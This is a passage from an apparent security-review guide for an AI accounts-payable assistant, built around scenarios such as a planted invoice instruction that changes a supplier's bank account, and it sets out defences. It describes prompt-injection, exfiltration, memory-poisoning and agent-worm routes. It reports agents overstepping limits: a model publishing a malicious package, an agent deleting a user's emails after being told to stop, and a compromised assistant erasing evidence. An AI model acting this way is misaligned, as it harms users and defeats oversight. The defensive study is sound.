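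That rule wouldn't stop S4, where the assistant causes harm by skipping a check, because a skipped check produces no tool call for the policy engine to hold. The company would need ordinary software that compares every invoice with the supplier's record and that only finance staff can turn off.

### Tools that change after approval

Chu describes a real incident involving Postmark, an email service. A compromised MCP server added a hidden BCC recipient to outgoing messages, which sent copies to an attacker for a long time before anyone noticed. The email rule in the worked example would miss an address that the server adds, because the rule checks the recipients before the call leaves the company.

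Malicious add-ons seem to be rare. Matsuoka cites a study of 98,380 public "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can install. The researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The true number may be higher because they ran behavioural tests only on skills that an initial screening had flagged.

A company can pin a tool, which means accepting one exact version and refusing any other. It can also require a signed definition, so that its software can check who issued the tool's description and whether anyone has altered it since. A component inventory records these details for everything that affects the agent's behaviour. Software suppliers already produce a similar list, called a software bill of materials. Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that adds the model, the standing instructions, the initial contents of memory and the connected tool servers.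 This is a proposal and not yet a standard. Following its minimal format, the entry for the document converter might read:

```
name:          invoice-converter
version:       2.4.1
sha256:        a3f9...
permissions:   read one uploaded document
signature:     converter's operator
last reviewed: 1 March 2026
```

The third line is a hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if the file does. A reviewer who has only this manifest and the files it refers to can establish some things and not others:

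| Item | What the reviewer can check | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The entry gives an exact number, not "latest" | Whether the operator's machines run that version |
| Hash | It matches the description the company approved | Whether the assistant's software compares hashes when it connects |
| Permissions | They fit the tool's job | Whether anything enforces them |
| Signature | It is valid, if the reviewer has the signer's public key | Whether an intruder controls the signer's systems |
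| Review date | The review came after this version's release | What the review covered |

The reviewer should also ask who controls each package name in the manifest, because any outsider can publish malicious code under an unregistered name. Matsuoka recounts a cyber-security evaluation at Anthropic in which fictional instructions named a package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model under test created a malicious package and published it there under that name. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

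In scenario S5, the converter changes after approval, and a hash may not detect the change. The converter runs on its operator's machines, so the company can pin its description but not its program. The hash would still match if the program started altering account numbers. Among the risks that remain after signing and inventory checks, Chu lists a supplier whose signature is valid but whose systems are compromised. The company could reduce this risk by running a pinned copy of the converter in its own sandbox, or by having a clerk compare the amount and account number with the original invoice.

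When a tool's description, permissions or version differ from what was approved, the software should block the tool until someone has reviewed the change. If it only sends an alert, the assistant may read the new description before anyone responds. Pinning a tool to its approved version may also keep the company running a version with a known flaw, so each inventory entry needs an owner who checks for updates.

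### Requests between agents

Suppose the company splits the assistant in two. A mail agent reads invoices, and a records agent looks up and updates supplier records. The mail agent's output is an input to the records agent, and the reviewer should mark it as untrusted whenever the mail agent has read anything from outside.

Authenticated messages let the records agent's software confirm that a request came from the mail agent, so an outsider can't impersonate the mail agent. They don't help if an invoice has already steered the mail agent, which will then send the attacker's request under its own valid signature. Chu makes the same point about attacks that spread from agent to agent, since each compromised agent passes the attack on through its normal channel. The message also has to carry the labels of the data in it, as in the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested.

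Delegation can give an agent more power than anyone intended. The mail agent can't change a supplier's record itself, but it can ask the records agent to do it. OWASP describes a loop in which an attacker passes a request back and forth between agents until one grants access because it assumes another has already checked the request.

To prevent this, rights should only narrow as a request moves along. If *D*ᵢ is the set of actions that the request permits at step *i*, then at the next step

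*D*ᵢ₊₁ = *D*ᵢ ∩ *A*ᵢ₊₁ ∩ *T*ᵢ₊₁

where *A*ᵢ₊₁ is what the receiving agent may do and *T*ᵢ₊₁ is what its part of the task requires. If a clerk's request permits only reading Harlow Paper's record, the records agent can't change that record or open any other while handling the request, even though its own account could.

The reviewer needs to know which component works out *D*. An access system can enforce the limit by issuing a narrower token at each step, but a sentence in the message such as "acting for the clerk, read only" can't, because a model has to interpret it.

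The company can also separate agents that read from agents that act, much as the dual-model pattern separates two models. The mail agent would have no tools except the mailbox and the converter, and would pass on only a supplier number, an amount and a date.

Matsuoka reports a test, AgentWorm, that shows why the acting agent needs limits outside the model. Researchers sent one malicious message to OpenClaw, the open-source agent mentioned earlier. The message led the agent to save an instruction in its startup configuration, follow it after a restart and pass it to other agents. The whole chain succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and in a separate test the saved instruction survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Filtering agents' commands could block the immediate harm, but an agent could still keep the instruction and spread it. Even the most specific warning in the prompt cut the success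 rate only from 65% to 37%, while temporary sandboxes that couldn't write to the host's configuration cut it to zero.

Matsuoka also works out which controls would stop a dormant instruction from causing damage across many agents. The instruction can reach them in three ways:

(*R* ∧ *G*) ∨ (*S* ∧ *G*) ∨ *P*

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". *R* is a common release that already contains the instruction, *S* is planting it in memory or configuration after release, *G* is a trigger that reaches many agents, and *P* is spread from one agent to another. To close every route, the company has to block both *G* and *P*, or all three of *R*, *S* and *P*. Scanning new releases blocks only *R*, so an attacker could still plant the instruction in memory later.

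All three routes also require the agent to have authority to do the damage. An authorisation check outside the model can remove that authority, so one reliable check blocks all three. In public records up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no attack that went all the way from a dormant instruction to damage across many agents.

### How much research covers slow threats

Chu's survey measures how research is spread across these problems. Chu searched four databases for work from January 2021 to April 2026 and narrowed 1,634 records to 116 papers. Chu then assigned each paper to one or more cells in a grid of seven layers and four timescales, according to the part of the system it mainly addressed and the delay between planting an attack and the harm. The result was 144 assignments:

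| Layer | One model call | One session | Across sessions | Drift or dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 2. Reasoning and planning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Coordination between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6. Outside components | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

"Drift" is gradual change with no single planted item, and a "dormant" attack stays inactive in the model's weights or training data until it is triggered. The last two columns of layers 5 to 7 make up 21% of the grid but contain only nine assignments, or 6.3% of the total.

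The exact share deserves some caution because no second person checked Chu's coding. Chu assigned doubtful cases to the lower layer and the shorter timescale, which moves papers out of the sparse region, but also admitted 26 recent papers because they covered thinly studied areas. The share stayed between 4.8% and 8.3% when Chu dropped or reassigned papers, but such tests can't detect a consistent bias in one coder's judgement. Chu also describes the threats in this region as the most severe, but the coding rules don't score severity.

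A second survey, *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), gives some support. It rates model-centred defences as well established and calls work on risks between agents "largely exploratory". It mostly covers literature from 2022 to 2025, so the two surveys probably share many papers.

S4 falls outside the sparse region because six assignments concern memory attacks across sessions. The grid has only one assignment for outside components across sessions, so reviewers have much less to cite for S5 if the harm appears weeks after the change.

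Chu also examined ten benchmarks for agent security and found that none tests attacks across sessions, slow drift or dormant attacks. One of the ten is AgentDojo, the source of most of the results for Progent, CaMeL and FIDES. Those results therefore don't show how well the three systems would handle a note that an agent saves in one session and reads in another. The finding applies only to the ten benchmarks as of April 2026. It also overstates the gap for dormant attacks, because Chu's survey cites BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for them.

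Without a shared test, a reviewer can't compare one memory defence with another. Chu reports that A-MemGuard, which saves a memory only if several sources agree on it, stopped more than 95% of attacks while reducing throughput by about 15%. But that percentage doesn't show how the defence would perform if an attacker sent several invoices that repeat the same false statement. Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting an attack and testing its effect.

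Matsuoka adds that proving each step of an attack can happen doesn't prove that the whole path has happened. An entry for S4 should therefore state which steps the evidence covers, for example: "Separate notes stores limit a planted note to one clerk's sessions. The storage configuration and account permissions, exported on 3 June, show the separation. Published experiments show that planted records can change an agent's behaviour, but they did not test this assistant. No benchmark in Chu's April 2026 survey tests attacks across sessions."

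## Human approval, logging and recovery

Many of the controls described so far leave difficult cases to a person. The email rule requires the clerk's approval before a message is sent, and Progent requires someone's approval before it expands a policy. These controls work only if the person decides correctly. Some harmful actions will still get through, so the company also needs records of what happened and ways to limit or repair the damage.

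### What approval requires

Approval works as a control under four conditions:

- The person sees the action that the software will carry out, including its arguments.
- They can check it against a source that the agent did not supply.
- They have time to make the check.
- They can refuse, and a refusal stops the action.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that a person "in the loop" has no meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or are consulted after the important change has been made.

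Some systems fail the last condition. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instructions were only more text for the model to interpret. To enforce approval, ordinary software has to hold the call until the person approves it, then run exactly the call the person saw.

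### Changing a supplier's bank details

Suppose the accounts-payable company lets the assistant prepare changes to bank details but requires a clerk to approve them. In S2, a stranger's email has led the assistant to propose a new account number for the supplier Harlow Paper. The clerk might see this prompt:

```
Harlow Paper has moved to a new bank and sent its new details.
Update the supplier record?

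[Approve]   [Refuse]
```

The model wrote the first sentence of the approval prompt after reading the stranger's email. The prompt doesn't show the account number, and if the clerk checks the summary against the email, the two will match because the model based the summary on that email. A careful clerk could therefore approve the fraud.

A better prompt takes its facts from the database and the held call, and sends the clerk to someone outside the conversation:

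```
Change bank account: Harlow Paper
Current account ends 4417. Proposed account is hidden.
Source of proposed account: email from an outside sender

Call Harlow Paper on the number that finance has on file.
Person spoken to:                 ____________
Account number they gave you:     ____________

[Submit]   [Refuse]
```

This is out-of-band confirmation: checking a request through a channel that the requester does not control. The software compares the number the clerk enters with the one in the held tool call and rejects the change if they differ. Hiding the proposed number makes it harder to approve the change without phoning, although a hurried clerk could still copy the number from the email. The company could discourage this by comparing a sample of approvals with its telephone records.

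The call-back works only if the clerk has the supplier's real telephone number. The assistant's update tool can currently change any field in a supplier's record, so a planted instruction could replace the telephone number first and the bank account a day later. The clerk would then call the attacker. The reviewer should look for a permission setting that stops the assistant from editing the contact number, and for a rule that finance staff can't take a new number from an incoming email.

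The same call would probably catch S6, in which an honest supplier mistyped its account number. It wouldn't help with S3, because a dishonest supplier would confirm its own genuine account.

The experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows why a check has to be easy, although it did not test call-backs. The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks with AI assistants they had compromised, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of those who saw a general notice at the start noticed a problem, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a constant reminder and 25.0% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact differences may be unreliable.

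Interruptions helped most when people could check the answer quickly. The alert raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% for a web-search assistant, but only from 9.3% to 15% for an email assistant. A clerk who sees only "verify this supplier" has to work out how to do it. Including a trusted number and a box for the answer in the prompt makes the check much easier.

### When the next step looks harmless

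Even an accurate approval prompt may omit the information that shows an action is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user allows it to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to recognize that it shouldn't be sent.

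The researchers compared four approval screens with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's original restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
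| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Software that tracked each file's origins supplied this information without relying on the agent's account of its own work.

The study supports giving approvers more evidence than a description, but offers weaker support for any particular way of arranging it. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Each screen had only 20 participants. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

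### Approval fatigue

Security researchers knew before AI agents existed that people stop reading prompts they see too often. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to or understood Android permission screens. In a large 2013 study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design, so people don't ignore every warning.

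Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so neither figure proves that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read some requests more critically than others.

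In a more direct test, researchers replaced one permission prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, without telling the 1,053 paid testers what they were measuring. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have taken more care with their own projects, and Anthropic used the results to promote an automated alternative. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

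People refused harmful requests more often in studies where those requests were common:

| Study and type of prompt | Harmful or excessive requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Anthropic, coding session | 1 in a session | 13.6% |

The studies used different tasks and participants, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. Attacks on an accounts department should also be rare, so the last of the three rows is the most relevant. A company that reports good results from an exercise full of fake attacks has probably overestimated how well its clerks perform during ordinary work.

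Some people avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore count approvals given out of exhaustion as consent.

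### Would fewer prompts solve the problem?

A common reply is that companies should ask less often and at better moments. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models why this might work. If a person has already reviewed *ℓ* requests and can handle *C* before tiring, the model sets their reliability at

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With *C* = 25, the person makes no mistakes during the first 25 reviews. By the 65th, they catch only one dangerous action in five. In a simulation with 125 difficult actions, sending every action to this person let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 64% of the actions let through 42%. OWASP's list of threats includes overwhelming the human reviewer, which would exploit the same fatigue.

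The benefit of asking for approval less often follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. The simulation shows that more approvals *can* make a system less safe, but a company can't use it to work out how many are too many.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested the timing of prompts with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. A model chose checkpoints during each task, based on how often the agent failed and how long a check and a repair would take. Compared with a single check at the end, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54%, and each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to examine. Most of the savings came when the agent made errors early in a task. The agents' mistakes were unintentional, so the experiment doesn't show that well-timed prompts help people spot deception.

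Yan found that cutting the number of prompts can reduce protection. The study followed 113 people without software backgrounds through a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions, 7 of them beyond its task. One group had to allow or refuse each action as it came up. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

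The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than the group that decided on each action separately. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the rule-writers saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, and the researcher later recruited additional participants for that group alone. Even so, fewer prompts didn't make people more careful in this test.

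The "never" rules did stop every action they covered. This suggests replacing prompts with rules set in advance where possible. For example, the company could forbid the assistant from changing several suppliers' accounts in one session. It could let harmless actions run without a prompt and reserve the call-back for individual account changes, which might occur a few times a month.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a commercial example of such tiers. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before some actions, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined the riskiest tasks. For the accounts-payable assistant, the reviewer should ask how many requests each clerk approves per day, what share they refuse and the median time they take. A clerk who approved 400 account changes in an average of two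 seconds each did not make the call-backs.

### What the log has to contain

If approval fails, the company has to find out what the agent did and why. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that nobody can take remedial action without a detailed record of the problematic conduct. For S2, a useful record would look like this:

| Field | Example for S2 | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
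| Request | "Process this morning's mail", with the time | Whether the clerk asked for the change |
| Content read | Copies of the email and converted invoice | Where the new account number came from |
| Proposed call | Supplier update, Harlow Paper, new account number | What the model tried to do, even if software refused |
| Policy decision | Sent for approval under version 14 of the rules | Which rule applied at that moment |
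| Approval | The clerk's answer and the exact screen they saw | Whether the clerk had the right information |
| Result | Database accepted the change; old number ended 4417 | What changed and what to restore |
| Identity | Clerk, agent, database account and model version | Whose authority the agent used |

Every log entry also needs a time and a shared session number so that the investigator can put the entries in order. Many systems log only the call and its result, which makes S2 and S6 look identical because both appear as a valid account changing a bank number. The investigator needs the original request and the content the model read to tell a planted instruction from an unprompted mistake.

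Gaps in the record also make automated detection worse. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the event data from their monitoring software, it detected 64% of multi-step violations, down from 86%. The software returns "unknown" when evidence is missing, which is safer than reporting that it found no violation.

The agent must not be able to alter its own log. In one scenario that Li and colleagues built, a compromised email assistant sends out private information and then deletes the message. An agent that could edit its log could remove the evidence in the same way. Even without an attacker, an agent might delete log files while clearing disk space. The software around the model should therefore write the log, under an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The log can include the model's explanation of its actions, but only as a statement by the model, because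 the call that the software received is better evidence.

Guidance from AWS and SANS, as summarised by Help Net Security, recommends sending every prompt, tool call and response to immutable storage, where nobody can alter a record during a set period. To confirm this on paper, the reviewer looks for the retention setting, the list of accounts that can shorten it, and the permissions of the agent's own account. The reviewer should also ask whether the agent keeps working when the log is unavailable. If it does, no one can reconstruct what it did during an outage.

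### Detection delay and the time to harm

A log or an alert prevents harm only if someone responds before the harm occurs. If *D* is the time until detection, *R* the time needed to respond, and *H* the time until harm, the company needs

*D* + *R* < *H*

This timeline uses invented numbers for S2:

| Time | Event | Hours since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The assistant changes Harlow Paper's account number | 0 |
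| Wednesday, 09:00 | Finance reads a daily report of changed accounts | 24 |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | Finance has called the supplier and can restore the old number | 27 |
| Thursday, 14:00 | The payment system sends the week's payments | 53 |
| Friday, 10:00 | A weekly log review would show the change | 73 |
| Three weeks later | Harlow Paper would ask why no money has arrived | About 500 |

The daily report works because 24 + 3 hours is less than 53 hours, while a weekly review would be too late. If the assistant made the same change at 13:30 on Thursday, only 30 minutes would remain before the harm, and the daily report would also be too late. The reviewer should use the shortest possible time to harm, because an attacker can choose when to send an email.

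The company can lengthen that time, for example by having the payment system block payments to an account for three working days after a change. Anyone who read the daily report every working day would then always see it before the payment went out.

S1 has no such delay once a web request containing supplier data has been sent. An alert one minute later can stop further requests but can't retrieve the data already sent. According to Help Net Security, the guidance measures exposure in minutes even though agents act in milliseconds. It therefore recommends circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it exceeds a set threshold, such as looking up 20 suppliers in a minute. It also advises collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning detection rules, so a newly installed alert deserves little credit in a review.

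### Undoing, compensating and limiting harm

The company's options for recovery depend on the kind of action. A reversible action can be undone completely, such as a change to a supplier's postal address when nobody has used the new address yet. The company can't undo a compensable action but can make up for it at a cost, such as by paying a supplier again after sending the first payment to the wrong account. An irreversible action, such as disclosing confidential data, leaves harm that the company can't remove by undoing the action or spending money.

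An action's category can change over time. The altered account number in S2 is reversible until Thursday at 14:00. After the payment, restoring the old number corrects the record but doesn't recover the money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents and may be impossible for irreversible actions. The best measure therefore varies:

| Measure | Reversible: altered record | Compensable: misdirected payment | Irreversible: disclosed data |
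|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Restores the old value | Corrects the record but not the payment | No effect |
| Staged execution | Gives someone time to reject the change | Holds the payment until someone confirms the account | Prevents disclosure if someone refuses the held message |
| Rate limit | Leaves fewer records to repair | Reduces the number of wrong payments | Reduces how much data leaves |
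| Spending cap | No effect | Limits the size of the loss | No effect |
| Credential revocation | Stops further changes | Stops new changes, but existing payments may continue | Stops further disclosure through that credential |

Undoing an agent's change requires a copy of the old value that the agent can't damage. Help Net Security reports advice to keep backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't access. A backup schedule shows only that the company intends to make copies, so the reviewer should also ask for the record of the last successful restoration.

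Staged execution separates preparing an action from completing it. The assistant might draft an email for a clerk to send, or propose an account change that takes effect after a call-back. Staged execution is the only measure in the table that can prevent all three kinds of harm, but it brings back approval fatigue if too many actions wait for a person.

Automatic limits can reduce this burden. Claude Code allows edits inside a project without a separate check because developers can review them through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. Commands that could do more damage go to a classifier, according to Anthropic. An accounts department could let the assistant correct postal addresses if the database keeps every old value, but hold changes to bank details for review.

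Rate limits and spending caps set an upper bound on the loss when every other control has failed. Suppose the assistant can change at most *n* account numbers a day, the company needs *d* days to detect and stop an attack, and the payment system pays no more than *m* to a recently changed account. If each changed account receives one payment, the loss can't exceed

*n* × *d* × *m*

Two changes a day for two days, with a cap of €5,000 each, give a limit of €20,000. The payment system has to enforce the cap, because the assistant has no payment tool that the company could restrict. The count must not reset with each new session, as with the limit on emails.

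Revoking the assistant's credentials stops new calls if it also cancels tokens already issued, but it doesn't stop the effects of earlier calls. In S2, the payment system has its own credentials and would still pay the altered account on Thursday, so the incident procedure must require staff to suspend payments to every account changed since the attack began. Staff can find those accounts only if the log recorded each change and the assistant could not erase those records.

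## Filling in the control matrix

Filling in a control matrix mostly means deciding where each control acts along a scenario's route to harm. Even a well-built control can have no effect on a scenario if the harm takes a different route.

### The procedure

The reviewer repeats five steps for each scenario:

1. Split the scenario into steps, each naming one component and what it does. Note which steps are essential and which are alternatives.
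2. Place each control at the step where it acts. If it acts on none of them, leave it out of that scenario.
3. Record its effect as one of five: blocks, makes less likely, limits damage, detects or reverses.
4. Write down the condition on which the effect depends, and the document that shows the condition holds.
5. Assume that the model does exactly what an attacker wants. Cross out every model-dependent control, follow the steps again and record the harm that is still possible.

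S1, in which supplier data leaves the company, has four essential steps. A stranger's email reaches the mailbox (1), the email enters the context (2), the model follows the planted instructions (3), and the lookup tool returns other suppliers' records (4). The data can then leave in an email (5a), in a web request (5b) or through an image in the summary (5c). In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", S1 needs

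1 ∧ 2 ∧ 3 ∧ 4 ∧ (5a ∨ 5b ∨ 5c)

Blocking any one of the first four steps stops the whole scenario, but blocking the exit means closing all three alternatives.

The assumption in step 5 of the procedure sets an upper limit on the harm and doesn't predict how often the model will fail. Tests reported in *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a paper on agents that serve several customers from one system, support making this assumption. Responses to identical planted instructions varied by model. Claude refused all 26 blatant ones and the current GPT-5.6 models refused all 30, while earlier GPT and Gemini configurations complied in 18 and 27 of 36 cases. Another test used a request that a legitimate user might well make. Some models declined it, but all 26 attempts to carry it out succeeded because the interface allowed them. A detector can't determine whether such a request is authorized.

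### The completed matrix

Suppose the company has added these controls to the accounts-payable assistant and supplied documents for each:

- An input classifier withholds emails, converted documents and web pages that it flags as containing planted instructions.
- A confirmation instruction in the prompt tells the model to ask the clerk before changing bank details.
- The email rule permits messages only to the signed-in clerk or, with the clerk's approval, to one approved contact.
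- Each clerk has a separate notes store, and notes expire 30 days after the date of their original source.
- The assistant's software refuses to use the converter if the hash of its description has changed.
- Finance staff read a daily report of changed bank accounts and can restore an old number.
- A written policy requires finance to approve every change of bank details.

The assistant's database account can still change any field, and the web fetch tool can still reach any address.

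| Scenario | Step | Control | Effect | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1. Supplier data leaves | Email enters the context | Input classifier | Makes less likely | It recognises the planted text | Settings export; no miss rate for invoices |
| S1 | Data leaves by email | Email rule | Blocks strangers' addresses | Every message passes through the policy engine | Rule file and engine settings, 3 June |
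| S1 | Data leaves by web request or image | None | None | None | Proxy export allows any site |
| S2. Bank details change | Email enters the context | Input classifier | Makes less likely | As for S1 | As for S1 |
| S2 | Model proposes the change | Confirmation instruction | Makes less likely | The model obeys it | Prompt file |
| S2 | Altered number waits for payment | Daily report | Detects | Finance reads it before the payment run | Three months of signed reports |
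| S2 | Altered number waits for payment | Restoring the old number | Reverses the change, but not a payment | Finance acts before the payment run | Report lists old and new numbers |
| S3. False invoice looks genuine | Every step | None | None | None | None |
| S4. Planted note persists | Email enters the context | Input classifier | Makes less likely | As for S1 | As for S1 |
| S4 | Later session reads the note | Separate stores | Limits damage to one clerk | Each session opens only that clerk's store | Storage permissions, 3 June |
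| S4 | Later session reads the note | Expiry | Limits damage to 30 days | The model can't reset the date | Storage settings, 3 June |
| S5. Converter changes | New description loads | Hash check | Blocks | The software compares hashes at every connection | Manifest and software settings |
| S5 | Changed program alters an invoice | None | None | None | The program runs on the operator's machines |
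| S6. Assistant oversteps | Model decides to change the record | Confirmation instruction | Makes less likely | The model obeys it | Prompt file |
| S6 | Assistant emails the supplier | Email rule | Detects | The clerk reads the message before approving it | Rule file, 3 June |
| S6 | Altered number waits for payment | Daily report and restoring the old number | Detects and reverses, as for S2 | As for S2 | As for S2 |

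The email rule works as designed but doesn't change the worst case in S1. With the classifier crossed out, the model reads every supplier's record and requests a page on the attacker's site with the details in its address. The model sends no email, so the rule has nothing to check. If the company also blocked web requests, the details could still get out through the image in the summary.

In S3, the false invoice, the attacker wants the model to work as intended and report that the supplier's details match the database. Blocking planted instructions wouldn't help, because the invoice contains none. Designs that keep outside text away from decisions don't help either, because the false statement is part of the data the assistant has to process. Only someone inside the company can confirm whether anyone ordered the work.

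S6 has no attacker, so the reviewer assumes that the model makes the worst mistake its tools permit. The classifier doesn't help because there is no attack to find. The email rule still works because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and it gives the clerk a chance to notice a message confirming a change that nobody requested. The daily report works for the same reason. The confirmation instruction also deserves more credit here than in S2, as OpenAI's tests suggested. But neither the instruction nor the report stops the database from accepting the change.

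### Four common errors

Reviewers often credit a control against a threat that takes a different path. A security plan might list the email rule against "payment fraud", although S2 changes an account number without sending email. Chu states a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. This is a useful warning, but comparing layers won't reveal every such error, because email and web fetch both belong to Chu's tool layer and a rule on one does nothing about the other.

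One control may also appear under two names. The classifier's supplier might call it a "prompt firewall" while the company's plan calls it "input screening", and a careless reviewer would count two filters. Control catalogues also make double counting easy. A table in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) matches prompt injection with three controls from NIST's SP 800-53, including AC-3 (access enforcement) and AC-6 (least privilege), but a single database permission could satisfy both AC-3 and AC-6. The reviewer can avoid double counting by naming the component and setting behind each entry, then merging entries where both match.

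Treating detection as prevention hides the time between an alert and a response. The daily report doesn't stop S2, and it would come too late for a change made shortly before Thursday's payment run. The same error can distort test results. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that could allow an agent's action, block it or refer it to a person. One filter missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. If nobody handles the referrals, the 9.8% figure applies.

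The matrix omits the company's written policy because no component carries it out. The policy requires finance to approve changes, but the permission export shows that the assistant can make them without that approval. NCSC's *Vendor Security Assessment* advises telecoms operators and other buyers to base assessments on the security behaviour a vendor has implemented, and not to rely only on the vendor's documentation. The policy still shows the reviewer what the company intended and provides a standard for the finding.

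### What two filters add up to

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual calculation multiplies the miss rates. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, they jointly miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how quickly this produces tiny numbers: ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases.

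Filters often miss the same attacks, however. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on accelerator safety, separates failures with a common cause from the rest. With *q*꜀ as the chance that a common cause defeats both barriers, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ as their chances of failing when it doesn't, the joint failure rate is

*P* = *q*꜀ + (1 − *q*꜀) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

Suppose half of each filter's misses share a cause. Out of 1,000 attacks, each filter misses 100, and 50 of these are the same for both. Each filter also misses 50 of the remaining 950, and about 3 of these overlap by chance. Both filters therefore miss about 53 attacks, or 5.3%, which is about five times the estimate for independent filters. Adding a third filter with the same weakness would only reduce the number of attacks that get past every filter to about 50.

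Reliability engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher ones for components that share an environment, a design or maintenance. For two filters that each miss 10%, the effect is:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Joint miss rate |
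|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

Filters built on language models can be close to the 50% row. Yang tested several filters on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. Instead, both missed 5.2% of the actions, about half of each judge's misses. A filter that used fixed rules to match text patterns missed 13.4% on its own. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

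This result favours combining different kinds of control, with some limits. Yang detected no link between the rules' errors and the judges' but couldn't establish independence. The rules missed 52.9% of actions from an area they didn't cover, and their errors overlapped much more with the judges' on another team's examples. Nobody adapted their attacks to the filters either. An attacker who did would look for cases that both the rules and the judges miss, and an average over ordinary cases is weak evidence of how hard those are to find.

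Some layers limit the harm even when they fail to stop an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an output filter with defences that rely on a model, and reports that the output filter alone stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. Stacking the model-reliant defences without the filter didn't stop every leak, but it held the worst leak to a severity of 0.10, compared with 0.9 or more for each defence alone. The attacks sought secrets that the researchers had embedded, which are probably easier to filter than a supplier's details in free text.

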